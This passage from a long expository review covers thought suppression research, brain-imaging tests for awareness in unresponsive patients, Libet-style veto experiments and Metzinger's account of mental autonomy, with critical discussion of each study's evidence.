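
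### Reports of words that came to mind anyway

In 2012, Levy and Anderson began asking people after each trial how much they had thought of the partner: never, briefly or often. On a no-think trial, an answer of "briefly" or "often" counts as an intrusion. Nardo and Anderson explain that offering "briefly" encourages people to report even faint or doubtful thoughts. People whose intrusions decline faster with practice often forget more later.

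People reported intrusions on about half of the no-think trials in the recordings that Hellerstedt and colleagues analysed. These failures are more interesting than the successes for anyone looking for a mental veto.

Hellerstedt and colleagues recorded the voltage on people's scalps, which follows brain activity within milliseconds. They examined a slow negative shift in voltage that earlier research had linked to holding something in mind. When people deliberately thought of a word, the shift began about half a second after the cue and continued to the end of the three-second recording. When an unwanted word intruded, the shift ended within 1.3 seconds. The researchers also measured the shift's duration for each person at a single electrode, and it averaged 909 milliseconds for deliberate thoughts and 579 for intrusions. They interpret this to mean that people noticed the unwanted word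 and pushed it out, as instructed.

This is close to what a veto should look like, because the thought had begun and the brain signal that went with it ended early. But it ended early only in comparison with trials in which people were trying to hold a word in mind for as long as the cue was visible. An unwanted word might fade in half a second without anyone pushing it out. Testing this would require trials in which the cue has a partner but people are not told to keep the partner in mind or expel it. The neutral cues in this experiment were single words with no partner, so they cannot provide that comparison. The voltage shift was also distributed differently across the scalp for intrusions than for words people deliberately held in mind, so an intrusion may not simply be a deliberate thought cut short.

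A second signal makes it harder to distinguish preventing a thought from stopping one. Between 300 and 450 milliseconds after the cue, people's brains responded differently to cues that had a partner than to single words. On no-think trials, this happened whether or not they later reported an intrusion. Hellerstedt and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the memory of the partner was starting to reactivate. If they are right, on some trials where people reported no intrusion, retrieval began and stopped without their becoming aware of the word. They had decided earlier to follow the instruction, but they could not have decided to stop that thought in response to noticing it.

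### Brain activity during suppression

In *Neural Systems Underlying the Suppression of Unwanted Memories*, Anderson, Ochsner and colleagues (2004) scanned people's brains during the task. According to Nardo and Anderson, several areas involved in control, including the dorsolateral and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, were more active when people suppressed a word than when they retrieved one. The hippocampus was less active during suppression. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus predicted how much each person forgot. Later analyses that pooled many studies found the extra prefrontal activity mainly on the right.

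Lower hippocampal activity during suppression than during retrieval is not very informative by itself, because people who are not retrieving anything should show it too. Other findings suggest that suppression involves more than not retrieving. Niczyporuk cites research in which hippocampal activity fell below baseline. People also tend to forget unrelated things they saw just before or after a no-think trial. This effect, called the amnesic shadow, suggests that suppression briefly disrupts the hippocampus as a whole, as well as affecting the unwanted word.

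The response to intrusions is the best evidence for regulation, meaning detecting and correcting a lapse. Nardo and Anderson report that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is most active when an unwanted memory intrudes, and that hippocampal activity falls further on those trials, as expected if people noticed the intrusion and then worked to get rid of it. However, brain scans are too slow to show directly that the thought came before the extra control.

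### Stopping a thought and stopping a movement

Anderson and Green modelled their task on experiments in which people have to stop a movement. If the same brain regions stop both movements and memories, that would support the idea that people stop thoughts in something like a literal sense. Apšvalka, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic targeting enables domain-general inhibitory control over action and thought*, scanned 24 people who alternated between the two tasks every 30 seconds. In the movement task, they pressed a button when they saw a coloured circle, but on a minority of trials a beep soon after the circle signalled them not to press. The delay before the beep kept adjusting so that each person managed to stop about half the time.

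Apšvalka and colleagues found that stopping a movement and suppressing a word both increased activity in the right dorsolateral and right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. The same regions appeared when they pooled 40 other studies of stopping movements and 16 of think/no-think, so alternating between the tasks probably did not cause the overlap. They also trained an algorithm to distinguish stopping a movement from making one, using activity within each region. It could then distinguish suppressing a word from thinking of one, and an algorithm trained on the word task could distinguish stopping a movement from making one. Using a model of how brain regions influence one another, they inferred that the two prefrontal regions reduced activity in the motor cortex when people stopped a movement and in the hippocampus when they suppressed a word. They call this dynamic targeting.

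The algorithm's success shows that the two tasks share more than a location in the brain, but it does not show that they share a stopping process. Both may be harder than the tasks they were compared with, and both require people to override a practised response. The targeting result helps with this problem, since general effort would not obviously affect the motor cortex in one task and the hippocampus in the other. But that result depends on a statistical model, and the experiment did not test whether interfering with the prefrontal cortex made suppression fail. For movements, Apšvalka and colleagues cite studies in which damage to the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, or stimulation of it, made people worse at stopping. Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, similarly accept that the imaging results are consistent with inhibition but warn against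 treating them as proof of a single causal pathway.

Castiglione and colleagues looked for a faster signal. When people successfully stop a movement, the right front of the brain produces stronger beta waves, rhythmic activity at about 16 cycles per second, than when they try to stop and fail. The researchers predicted in advance that suppressing a word would also increase beta waves there soon after the cue, and would do so more when the word stayed out of mind. Both predictions held in recordings from 41 people. As planned, the researchers replaced seven people whose recordings lacked the right frontal signal, so the result applies only to people who have it.

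Beta waves were stronger when people had no intrusion, whereas dorsolateral activity in the brain scans was greatest when they had one. These results may be compatible, because a quick response might keep the word from reaching awareness and a slower one might clear it away if it gets through. If so, the beta waves are evidence of prevention, and a veto would have to involve the slower response. In both the movement task and the word task, the experimenter signals when to stop, whereas in experiments on freely chosen inhibition people decide for themselves.

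### How well the forgetting replicates

Nardo and Anderson count more than a hundred published think/no-think studies and report that the vast majority found suppression-induced forgetting. Anderson co-invented the task, but he and Nardo acknowledge that about a dozen studies did not find the effect, including one by Bulevich and colleagues in 2006. They suggest that poor instructions, participants who disobeyed them or were tired, and differences between the people tested may explain these results.

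In 2021, Stramaccia and colleagues combined 96 results from 25 studies. For healthy people told to suppress memories directly, the effect size *d* was 0.66, where a positive number means that people forgot more suppressed items than baseline items. This is fairly large, but it is not the overall average. *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up* (Wolsink, Jacob and Merz, 2026) cites 0.28 for healthy people from the same analysis, and a range of about 0.20 to 0.40 from a 2025 analysis by Clark and colleagues. Stramaccia and colleagues found smaller effects when the instructions left the method open, and when the items were words rather than pictures. For people with psychological disorders or similar traits, *d* was only 0.17, which was not statistically significant.

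Publication bias does not seem to explain the average forgetting effect. Niczyporuk reports that most of Clark and colleagues' tests found no evidence of such bias, and that Stramaccia and colleagues found a hint of it that a formal test did not confirm. On this point, the evidence for forgetting is much stronger than the evidence for the white bear rebound.

Preregistered experiments have given weaker results. Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, ran the task online and found practically no effect, with *d* no higher than 0.06. The online format may have been the problem, but other researchers have found the effect online. Nardo and Anderson report that the same group then found the effect clearly in the laboratory with an identical procedure. However, Niczyporuk lists later papers by Wessel, Lehmann and colleagues, from the same circle of researchers,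 among the failures to find the effect, so the follow-up work may be less clear than Nardo and Anderson suggest.

Wolsink and colleagues tested 80 people in the laboratory, telling half to clear their minds and half to think of a substitute. Each person suppressed ten words, ten times each. The forgetting was statistically significant but small, and a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, did not support it. The researchers also found no delay in recalling suppressed words, though they had expected one. Such a delay would be useful in daily life because it would give other thoughts time to come to mind first. The final test used only the original cues, so it could not show whether suppression weakened memory for the words themselves.

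Averages may also hide large differences between people. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* combined two experiments and found that people who had been through more trauma forgot the words they suppressed, while those who had been through less showed no reliable forgetting. Whether an experiment finds forgetting could therefore depend partly on who takes part.

Nardo and Anderson describe a much larger test now under way, a registered replication with about 4,000 people in 21 countries that supporters and sceptics of the task are running together. They say they did not review its final protocol and cannot say whether it follows best practice, so they could still dispute a negative result. Kevin van Schie was due to present the project in Barcelona in May 2026. The session programme, APS's *Forgetting By Design* (2026), gives no figures for the project, but summarises the session's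 four talks as showing that memory suppression is observable and depends on context.

### Training people to suppress

If suppression is a skill, people might improve with training. Mamat and Anderson published the first study of suppression training in 2023, and Niczyporuk reports that it found benefits for health. In their version of the task, people suppress thoughts of future events they dread instead of the second word of a pair. According to Nardo and Anderson, research with this version has found that people become less apprehensive about the events they suppress. That may matter a great deal to people who worry, and it challenges the common view among clinical psychologists that suppression is harmful, but it is weaker evidence that people learned to stop thoughts. People who repeatedly see a reminder of a feared event without anything bad happening might become less afraid through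 familiarity alone.

*A mindful approach to controlling intrusive thoughts* (Ashton, Sambeth and Quaedflieg, 2023) tested a less direct kind of training. For ten days, 148 people either meditated with an app or listened to podcasts about the benefits of meditation, and then did the think/no-think task. Both groups became more mindful by the same amount, so the experiment could not show whether meditating helps. Across the two groups, more mindful people reported fewer intrusions and reduced them more with practice. But participants rated their own mindfulness and intrusions, so the same result could have appeared if people who like to think of themselves as focused reported more mindfulness and fewer intrusions.

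## Asking unresponsive patients to imagine, and reading the brain

The volunteers in the experiments described so far could all press a key or speak, so researchers could compare brain recordings with what people reported. Some people with severe brain injuries can do neither. A patient in a vegetative state opens her eyes and sleeps and wakes in cycles, but does nothing that doctors can clearly recognise as voluntary. Since 2006, researchers have asked such patients to imagine something specific and looked for matching brain activity. This reverses the white bear instruction but has the same difficulty, because the instruction itself names the thing the patient is supposed to think about.

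### Tennis and the rooms of a house

Adrian Owen and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, tested a 23-year-old woman five months after a road accident. While an fMRI scanner tracked blood oxygen in her brain, they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her home for 30 seconds at a time, alternating with rest. They compared her brain activity during each task with her activity at rest, and compared the resulting patterns with those of healthy volunteers.

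When researchers asked an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis, activity rose in her supplementary motor area, which is involved in planning movements. When they asked her to imagine her home, activity rose in regions involved in navigation, including the parahippocampal gyrus. Healthy volunteers showed the same two patterns.

Owen and colleagues concluded that she had understood the instructions and was imagining what they described. They also argued that she had decided to cooperate, since a healthy person can ignore such a request. They called this decision "a clear act of intention" and inferred from it that she was conscious.

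### Larger studies and a way to answer questions

In *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues gave the same two tasks to 54 patients, some in a vegetative state and others minimally conscious, meaning that they responded in limited or erratic ways. Five produced activity in the expected regions. Ropper notes in an accompanying editorial, *Cogito Ergo Sum by MRI*, that some patients first classed as vegetative showed signs of minimal consciousness when doctors examined them again. So part of the result may reflect how often doctors miss signs of awareness at the bedside.

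One of the five also answered questions. The researchers told him to imagine tennis for "yes" and walking through familiar places for "no", then asked about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. The cue to respond was always the word "answer". On five of six questions, his brain activity matched the pattern for the correct answer. On the sixth, the relevant regions showed almost no activity.

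*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024, *New England Journal of Medicine*) is the largest study so far. It pooled results from 353 adults at six centres, collected between 2006 and 2023. Patients had fMRI, EEG (which records voltages on the scalp) or, in about a third of cases, both. The tasks included imagining tennis, imagining opening and closing a hand, and trying to move the hand. A patient counted as responding if either method detected a response.

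| Diagnosis at the bedside | Patients | Responded on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, not following commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, following commands or speaking intelligibly | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

The study's main result comes from the first two rows combined. Of 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) responded on a scan or recording. Doctors call this cognitive motor dissociation. The 25% figure is sometimes quoted too broadly. For example, *Can she hear me?* (2026) gives "up to 1 in 4" for patients with a vegetative diagnosis, but Bodien and colleagues found one in five in that group.

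Only 38% of the patients who did follow commands at the bedside responded on a scan or recording. These tests miss many people who can understand an instruction, perhaps because imagining something for minutes takes more memory and persistence than squeezing a hand once. A smaller experiment, *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following*, detected tennis imagery in nine of ten healthy people, but in none of the three patients who could follow commands at the bedside. A patient who shows no response may be unaware, asleep, unable to keep the image in mind or unwilling.

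Positive results may also be unreliable. The detection rate in the multicentre study ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, and fMRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Of the patients who had both tests, 46% counted as responding, compared with 15% of those who had only one. Bodien and colleagues take this as a sign that using both methods catches more genuine responses, but a second test also makes a false positive more likely.

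Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, measured how often EEG analyses detect a response to a command that was never given. They took recordings from patients who had been given no commands, pretended that commands had occurred at set times, and ran ten published analyses on the recordings. Seven produced false positives in at most 6.9% of patients, and the other three in 14% to 23%. One of those three, published by Goldfine and colleagues in 2011, treated overlapping measurements from a single command as independent evidence. Correcting this cut its false positives from 22.9% to 0.8% in a new group of patients, and the corrected version still detected imagery in 93% of sessions with stroke patients.

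Bodien and colleagues list the Goldfine method among those their centres had tried on healthy people, so some of their 60 patients may be false positives. The number is hard to estimate because the centres used several methods and tested 11 of the 60 only with fMRI. The EEG problem also does not affect Owen's patient or Monti's, who were tested with fMRI.

### Whether the word "tennis" is enough

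A false positive would mean that the patient's brain had not responded. The better-known objection accepts that it responded, but questions whether she did anything deliberately. In *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, Greenberg (2007) pointed out that each of Owen's instructions ended by naming the thing to be imagined. Just hearing "tennis" might have primed brain regions involved in movement, even if she didn't take the sentence as an instruction.

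Nachev and Husain (2007), in a second comment with the same title, argued that Owen and colleagues had reasoned backwards. Imagining tennis produces a certain pattern of brain activity in healthy people, but it does not follow that anyone with that pattern is imagining tennis. Nachev and Hacker (2010) added in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state* that the supplementary motor area is active when people perform or imagine almost any action, watch someone else act, or hold back from acting. It also responds to things associated with action, even when people see them too briefly to notice. A patient who imagined playing chess would produce much the same activity as one who imagined tennis.

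The critics proposed experiments that could separate the explanations:

- Greenberg suggested a sentence that mentions tennis without asking for anything, "Sharleen was playing tennis." If the patient's brain responded in the same way, the word would be enough.
- He also suggested "Imagine visiting the rooms in your home after playing tennis." A patient who reacted only to the last word should show the tennis pattern, and one who understood the sentence should show the pattern for her home.
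- Nachev and Husain suggested comparing "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis". Owen and colleagues had compared it with an instruction to relax, which does not mention the game.

The last proposal resembles the later test of a vision-language model. A difference between the two instructions would be evidence against priming for the same reason. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. Healthy people told not to picture an apple still show traces of it in their visual cortex, so a patient could understand "do not imagine playing tennis", try to obey, and fail. She could also succeed, but the effort of holding back might activate the supplementary motor area.

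### How well the replies work

Owen and colleagues replied that the activity had lasted too long to be automatic. It continued for the full 30 seconds and stopped when they told the patient to rest, whereas a word normally produces a brief response. Nachev and Husain had already objected that the length of an fMRI signal proves little, because blood oxygen changes slowly. That delay explains why a signal would outlast a word by several seconds, but the response to one word should have largely faded well before 30 seconds.

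Duration is therefore good evidence against ordinary priming, but it does not rule out an unusual kind of priming in a damaged brain. Nachev and Hacker imagine a patient who can only repeat whatever activity the last instruction started, until another instruction arrives. They compare her to a keyboard with sticky keys. "Tennis" would start brain activity that continued until "relax" replaced it, and her scans would match those that Owen and colleagues obtained. Nobody has shown that such patients exist, but researchers know too little about these injuries to exclude the possibility.

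In their reply, Owen and colleagues also reported a version of Greenberg's control. They played a healthy volunteer sentences that contained the same key words but no instruction, and found no sustained activity like the patient's. This suggests that mentioning tennis is not enough to produce such activity in a healthy brain. But they tested only one volunteer, and the question was about the patient. Nachev and Hacker object in general to using healthy people to validate these tests, because the difference between a healthy brain and an injured one is what the researchers are trying to establish. Playing the same sentences to the patient would have been much more informative.

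Monti's question-answering is stronger evidence against priming than either of these. The question about the father's name mentions neither tennis nor walking, and the cue "answer" was the same every time. The earlier instructions had mentioned both images, so priming from them should have favoured neither. Which image appeared depended on a fact about the patient's life and a rule he had learned for the experiment. Automatic associations might make a familiar name produce more brain activity than an unfamiliar one, but they would not obviously produce tennis imagery when the name was correct and walking imagery when it was wrong.

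Question-answering also avoids the problem that the supplementary motor area responds to so many things. If the patient had imagined chess every time he meant "yes", the researchers would still have read his answers correctly. The method only needs two patterns that differ reliably, so what he pictures doesn't matter much. Ropper repeats Nachev and Husain's objection in his editorial, but he also thinks there are more persuasive arguments that this patient was truly communicating.

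The weakness is the small number of questions. If each answer were a coin toss, the chance of getting five out of five right would be

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

If the unreadable sixth answer counts as a mistake, the chance of getting at least five of six answers right by luck is 7/64, or about 11%. The true chance is probably lower, because random brain activity would not usually resemble either pattern clearly. Still, Nachev and Hacker are right that yes-or-no questions need a longer series than spelled-out words do, because a patient is very unlikely to spell a sensible word by accident.

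Researchers have since tried question-answering with EEG, which is cheaper and works at the bedside. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) tested 42 patients, including 14 in a vegetative state and 11 with locked-in syndrome, who are aware but almost completely paralysed. An algorithm could decode imagined movements from 73.8% of the patients, and 90% of those then answered yes-or-no questions. Surprisingly, vegetative patients did better on the questions than minimally conscious ones, apparently because of recordings in familiar voices. Given this and Gorenshtein and colleagues' results, it would help to know how often the procedure finds "answers" when nobody has asked a question.

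### Following an instruction and choosing to follow it

If Monti's patient was answering, he remembered a rule, recalled facts about his family and produced the right image. That is impressive compliance, and much more than a reaction to a word, but it need not involve the decision that Owen and colleagues attributed to their patient. Nachev and Husain argue that calling something a decision requires evidence of choice. They point out that if the woman's scan had shown nothing, Owen and colleagues would have concluded that she was unaware, without considering that she might have declined. The sixth question in Monti's experiment raises the same problem. The patient might have refused to answer, fallen asleep or lost track, and the scan would look the same in each case.

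Klein (2017), in *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State*, proposes that responsive patients resemble people with severe akinetic mutism, who cannot form and maintain intentions to act. The philosopher Neil Levy writes in a blog post, *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, that people with this condition rarely begin anything themselves, but with the right prompt they can follow instructions and even read a text and answer questions about it. Klein thinks the responsive patients are still probably conscious, while Levy doubts it.

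Klein's comparison covers answering questions as well as imagining tennis. A patient who answers correctly whenever someone prompts him might still be unable to start or abandon a train of thought by himself. Levy rejects the objection that prompting merely lets the patient use an ability he already has, because he thinks agency requires more flexibility and more independence from outside prompts than these patients show. The scans cannot settle whether the patients could direct their thoughts unprompted, because they imagined things only when researchers asked them to.

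Nachev and Hacker want to see a patient perform a task on one occasion and refrain from it on another, as evidence of choice. They also warn that a patient may have one ability without the other, and may, for example, be able to squeeze a hand on command but not to withhold a squeeze on command. But a patient who refrains when the experimenter tells him to is still following a command. In a stronger test, the patient would secretly pick one of the two images and later use the yes-or-no code to answer questions about which one he had picked.

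The end of each 30-second period, when the researchers said "relax" and the activity fell, is the closest these experiments come to testing whether patients can stop a thought. If the patients were imagining at all, they had already started by then. But the researchers chose when to stop, and a patient could have complied by letting her attention drift to the noise of the scanner.

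## Vetoing a prepared action and vetoing a thought

The unresponsive patients stopped imagining tennis when researchers told them to relax. In a veto, the thinker decides to stop. The best-known evidence that people can do this concerns movements. In *Do We Have Free Will?*, the physiologist Benjamin Libet (1999) reviews his experiments from the early 1980s, which compared the timing of people's wishes to move with the timing of their brain activity.

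### Libet's case for a veto

In Libet's experiment, nine people flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. They also watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds, and after each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Libet averaged the recordings over sets of 40 movements and found a slow change in voltage, called the readiness potential, that began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The participants' reports put the wish to move only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity. When he gave them weak electric pulses instead, they reported feeling each pulse about 50 milliseconds earlier than it occurred, so he corrected the 200 milliseconds to 150.

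By these figures, the brain starts preparing a movement about 400 milliseconds before the person knows she wants to make it. Libet concluded that conscious will does not start such movements but could still cancel them. In the last 50 milliseconds before the movement, the motor cortex is activating nerve cells in the spinal cord, and the rest of the cortex can no longer intervene. That leaves her 100 milliseconds for a veto after she becomes aware of wanting to move.

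Libet had two kinds of experimental evidence that people use this time to veto an action. First, some volunteers said that they had felt an urge to move and suppressed it. But the computer saved a recording only when the muscle became active, so he had no brain data from these vetoes. The second kind came from a task in which people prepared to move at a preset time and cancelled 100 to 200 milliseconds before it. A large readiness potential still appeared, which he took as a sign that they had really been preparing to act.

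A person can prepare to act without intending to act. An actor can raise a hand to slap someone without meaning to land the blow, and a volunteer who knows beforehand that she will cancel a movement could likewise prepare it without intending to make it. The spontaneous vetoes avoid this problem, but the only evidence for them is the volunteers' own reports.

It is also unclear how much the readiness potential reveals about decisions. According to the website Information Philosopher, the philosopher Alfred Mele argues that the potential may mark only the start of forming an intention. In that case, a person who stops at this stage has decided not to move before ever deciding to move. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* adds that some recent experiments seem to find no readiness potential before more deliberate choices. Flicking a wrist for no reason may therefore be a poor model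 for decisions that people care about.

### Choosing to stop and stopping on cue

In *To do or not to do*, Brass and Haggard (2007) looked for the brain activity that Libet could not record. They scanned people who prepared hand movements and then chose whether to make or cancel them. An area of the fronto-median cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was more active when people cancelled. According to *Grin and bear it!*, Brass and Haggard coined the term "intentional inhibition" for this kind of stopping, to distinguish it from stopping in response to a signal.

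Most research on stopping uses a signal, like the beep that told people not to press a button in the experiments on movements and memories. The experimenter decides when the person should stop, and the person has to notice the signal and cancel the action. In *Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping*, Kemp, Bazin and colleagues tried to separate noticing from cancelling. The pre-supplementary motor area, which lies in front of the area that was active in patients who imagined tennis, was more involved in cancelling. The inferior frontal gyrus was about equally involved in both. It is in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, one of the regions that help stop both movements and memories, so part of the overlap between the two kinds of stopping may come from noticing a cue.

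People who are good at stopping on cue may not be more likely to stop by choice. More impulsive people tend to do worse at stopping on a signal. But in *Choosing not to act*, people were free to act or hold back, and those who described themselves as more impulsive held back more often. The choice had no consequences, however, so holding back may have required little self-control.

Intentional inhibition is hard to study because a successful veto leaves no behaviour to measure. Someone who does not press a key may have cancelled at the last moment or decided several seconds earlier not to press it. Researchers have tried to make last-moment cancelling more likely by giving people a strong tendency to respond. Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014) did this with a marble game in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, and had the same people do a stop-signal task for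 comparison. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, a review, reports that the marble experiments pointed to parietal and lateral prefrontal areas, and in Schel's case also to the pre-supplementary motor area. Researchers have therefore not settled on one brain area for intentional inhibition.

### The last moment for cancelling a movement

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can still stop once the readiness potential has begun. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by the same research group, describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people each faced a light on a screen and used a foot to press a button on the floor. They won a point for pressing it while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red.

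At first the computer turned the light red at random times, and people won about two thirds of trials. The researchers then trained an algorithm on the brain recordings from this stage, so the computer could turn the light red when it detected that a movement was coming. After that, people won about one third of trials.

People rarely moved if the red light appeared more than 200 milliseconds before their calf muscle would have become active. If it appeared later, they could not avoid starting to move, although they sometimes stopped before pressing the button. The researchers call this limit the point of no return. It is an average, and they expect it to vary from one movement to the next.

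When someone saw an early red light and did not move, she might have cancelled a movement, or the computer might have wrongly predicted one. To check, the researchers had the computer record its prediction without changing the light on 40% of trials, and people went on to press the button. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement, so the computer could evidently detect movements that early. The researchers also looked for a second sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms before movement. They found it on the trials where people did not move after an early red light, but not when the light had turned red at random. This suggests that people had prepared a movement and cancelled it on at least some of the early-light trials.

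This supports Libet's view that the brain can start preparing a movement that then does not happen. But a red light signaled people to stop, so the experiment did not test whether they would have stopped on their own.

The duel's timing leaves open whether Libet's veto is possible. People become aware of wanting to move 150 to 200 milliseconds beforehand, which is at or past the 200-millisecond point of no return. That limit includes the time it takes to see the light and react to it. A person who changes her own mind does not have to see a light, so she might be able to cancel later. But her decision would also take time to form, and the duel did not measure how long.

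The limit also depends on what counts as moving. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes earlier findings that muscle activity can start and then stop before any visible movement. In its own experiment, people pressed on force sensors, and a movement became inevitable only once the force dropped below a certain level.

### Whether a veto can have unconscious causes

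If the wish to move begins unconsciously, the decision to cancel it might too. Libet proposed instead that the conscious veto may not need an unconscious process to produce it, and he argued that no experiment had shown otherwise.

Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, tried to provide one. On most trials, a coloured circle signalled whether people should press a key immediately, press it after the shortest possible delay, or choose between the two. "Inhibition" here means the short delay. People pressed the key either way, so the researchers inferred each free choice from its response time, counting the slower half of each person's free choices as delays. To encourage people to prepare before every circle, they paid them for fast responses when the circle signalled an immediate press.

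The scalp recordings, from 13 people, showed a voltage change that normally builds up before an expected signal. Between 150 and 50 milliseconds before the circle appeared, this change was larger when people later chose a fast response than when they chose a delay. It did not differ between fast and delayed responses when the circle told people which to make. Brain activity was therefore related to people's choices before they knew they would have a choice to make.

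The evidence is modest because the sample was small and the researchers did not correct for testing several time windows. Some slow responses might also have been lapses of attention, though Filevich and colleagues reply that delayed responses were about 600 milliseconds slower than rapid ones, far more than a lapse would usually cause. A more serious problem is that the brain was less prepared to act before people delayed their response. A veto is supposed to stop a prepared movement, but these people may have chosen to wait when there was little preparation to stop. Filevich and colleagues also accept that such background activity may matter much less when people have a strong reason to choose one way.

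Brain stimulation gives more direct evidence that choices not to act have physical causes. *Subthalamic stimulation causally modulates human voluntary decision-making to stay or go* reports that Parkinson's patients tended not to act when they were free to choose. Electrical stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, reversed this tendency.

Libet thought that a veto with unconscious causes would not be free. He attributes the opposite view to the psychologist Max Velmans, who held that a choice can begin unconsciously and still be the person's own. Libet objected that we do not hold people responsible for what they do unconsciously, for example during an epileptic seizure. In *Preconscious Free Will*, Velmans also doubts that conscious experiences control our actions at all, because an experience that results from a mental process comes too late to carry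 out that process.

But a seizure continues regardless of what the person knows or wants. Suppose a student feels an urge to shout an insult, remembers that her professor is in the room, and keeps quiet. Unconscious processes may have brought the professor to mind, but she would have shouted if she had thought she was alone. Her silence depended on what she knew and cared about, which is most of what people mean when they say that someone stopped herself. *Predict or classify* takes a similar position, keeping Libet's word "veto" for a process that specific brain networks carry out. The findings of Filevich and colleagues count against a veto without causes, but not against this kind.

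### Stopping a thought instead of a movement

Libet's veto relies on knowing about an act before performing it. You can know that you are about to stand up while you are still sitting down. But to know which thought you are about to have, you must already be thinking it, at least in part, so you learn of an unwanted thought too late to prevent it.

A person who has had one thought can still stop the thoughts that would follow. A student worried about an exam may imagine failing it and then telling her parents, and she could stop at any of these steps. A long train of thought can therefore be stopped partway, like a foot that has begun to move but has not yet pressed a button. There is much less to stop in a single word or image that lasts half a second.

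### Metzinger on mental autonomy

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) gives the most detailed account of vetoing thoughts in *The myth of cognitive agency*. He defines mental autonomy as the ability to control one's own mental functions, such as attention, memory and planning. The central part of this ability is the veto, which means that a mentally autonomous person could suspend or end any conscious mental process under way and knows that she could, even if she doesn't do so. Someone absorbed in a chess problem is mentally autonomous if she could drop it and knows that she could.

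Metzinger (2015), in *M-Autonomy*, lists four abilities: stopping a process, imposing rules on one's own thinking, choosing goals and sticking to them, and following reasons. All four involve what he calls second-order mental action, which aims to change another mental process. Examples include ending a violent fantasy and deliberately prolonging a pleasant daydream.

Metzinger contrasts mental actions with mental behaviours, which may serve a purpose but have no conscious goal and cannot be stopped at will. His main example is mind-wandering. A person cannot deliberately end a daydream until she notices that she is having one, and she does not notice while she is absorbed in it. The first thought of an episode usually surprises her, though she may become aware of the second.

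Metzinger may overstate how helpless people are when their minds wander. He argues that a person cannot stop her thoughts while her mind is wandering, because doing so would end the episode or turn it into something else, such as a controlled fantasy. By the same reasoning, nobody could stop dancing while dancing. A better argument is that a person has to notice a daydream before she can decide to stop it, and she doesn't control when she notices, much as suppression in Wegner's theory depends on an automatic monitor. But someone who regularly notices after about a minute has more control over her thoughts than someone who never does, and an all-or-nothing definition hides this difference. Metzinger also says that mental autonomy comes in degrees, and he describes a student in a boring lecture who nudges a daydream in a direction he likes and then lets it run again.

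Metzinger estimates that people lack mental autonomy for about two thirds of their conscious lives, but his own figures give a smaller share. He assumes that people's minds wander for 384 of 960 waking minutes, and adds 86 minutes of dreaming in REM sleep and 161 minutes of thought in other sleep stages:

(384 + 86 + 161) / (960 + 86 + 161) = 631 / 1,207, or about 52%.

If minds wandered for half the waking day, the top of the range Metzinger cites, the share would be 60%. He calls his estimates conservative because they leave out illness and intoxication, among other things. But they also treat all mind-wandering as uncontrolled. In *The Problem of Mental Action* (2017), he accepts that people start a considerable number of episodes on purpose, although he thinks they usually lose control of them.

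### Representing oneself as a thinker

Heartbeats and daydreams both happen inside a person, but she may experience working out a sum as something she does. Metzinger explains the difference with the epistemic agent model, the brain's representation of the person as someone who is directing her attention or thinking in order to know something, or who could do so. The model has to represent someone in control, a goal, and a link between them. A man trying to remember a phone number represents himself, the state of knowing the number, and his effort to recall it. When his mind wanders, this model collapses, and he may identify instead with an imagined version of himself at next week's job interview.

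Metzinger regards the model as an automatic process, not a little person inside the head who makes the decisions. He accepts that acts of inhibition have unconscious causes. In his words, "There is no free *won't*." He still holds that the whole person can exercise a veto.

Metzinger leaves open how much the model contributes to stopping a thought. He cites evidence that inhibition can happen without awareness. For example, signals not to act can activate prefrontal control areas even when people do not consciously see them. People may also believe they stopped a thought when they did not. A meditator may say that she noticed a daydream and brought her attention back to her breath, when the daydream had ended by itself and her brain made up the explanation afterwards. So neither the end of a thought nor a sincere report of having ended it is enough to show a veto.

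Metzinger suggests that the area Brass and Haggard identified may also carry out mental vetoes. That is a guess, since Brass and Haggard studied hand movements and the marble experiments pointed to other areas. He also says a machine could in principle have mental autonomy, because he defines it by what it does, not what it is made of. But his definition refers to conscious processes, so anyone who applies it to a machine must either establish that the machine is conscious or replace that part with something measurable.

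### Setting thoughts going and choosing them

The philosopher Galen Strawson claims that we mostly set thoughts going and then wait for them to arrive. If you try to remember who starred in a film, you can picture the poster or run through the alphabet, but the name then comes to you or it doesn't. In his view, all you do is prepare and return to the question when your attention drifts.

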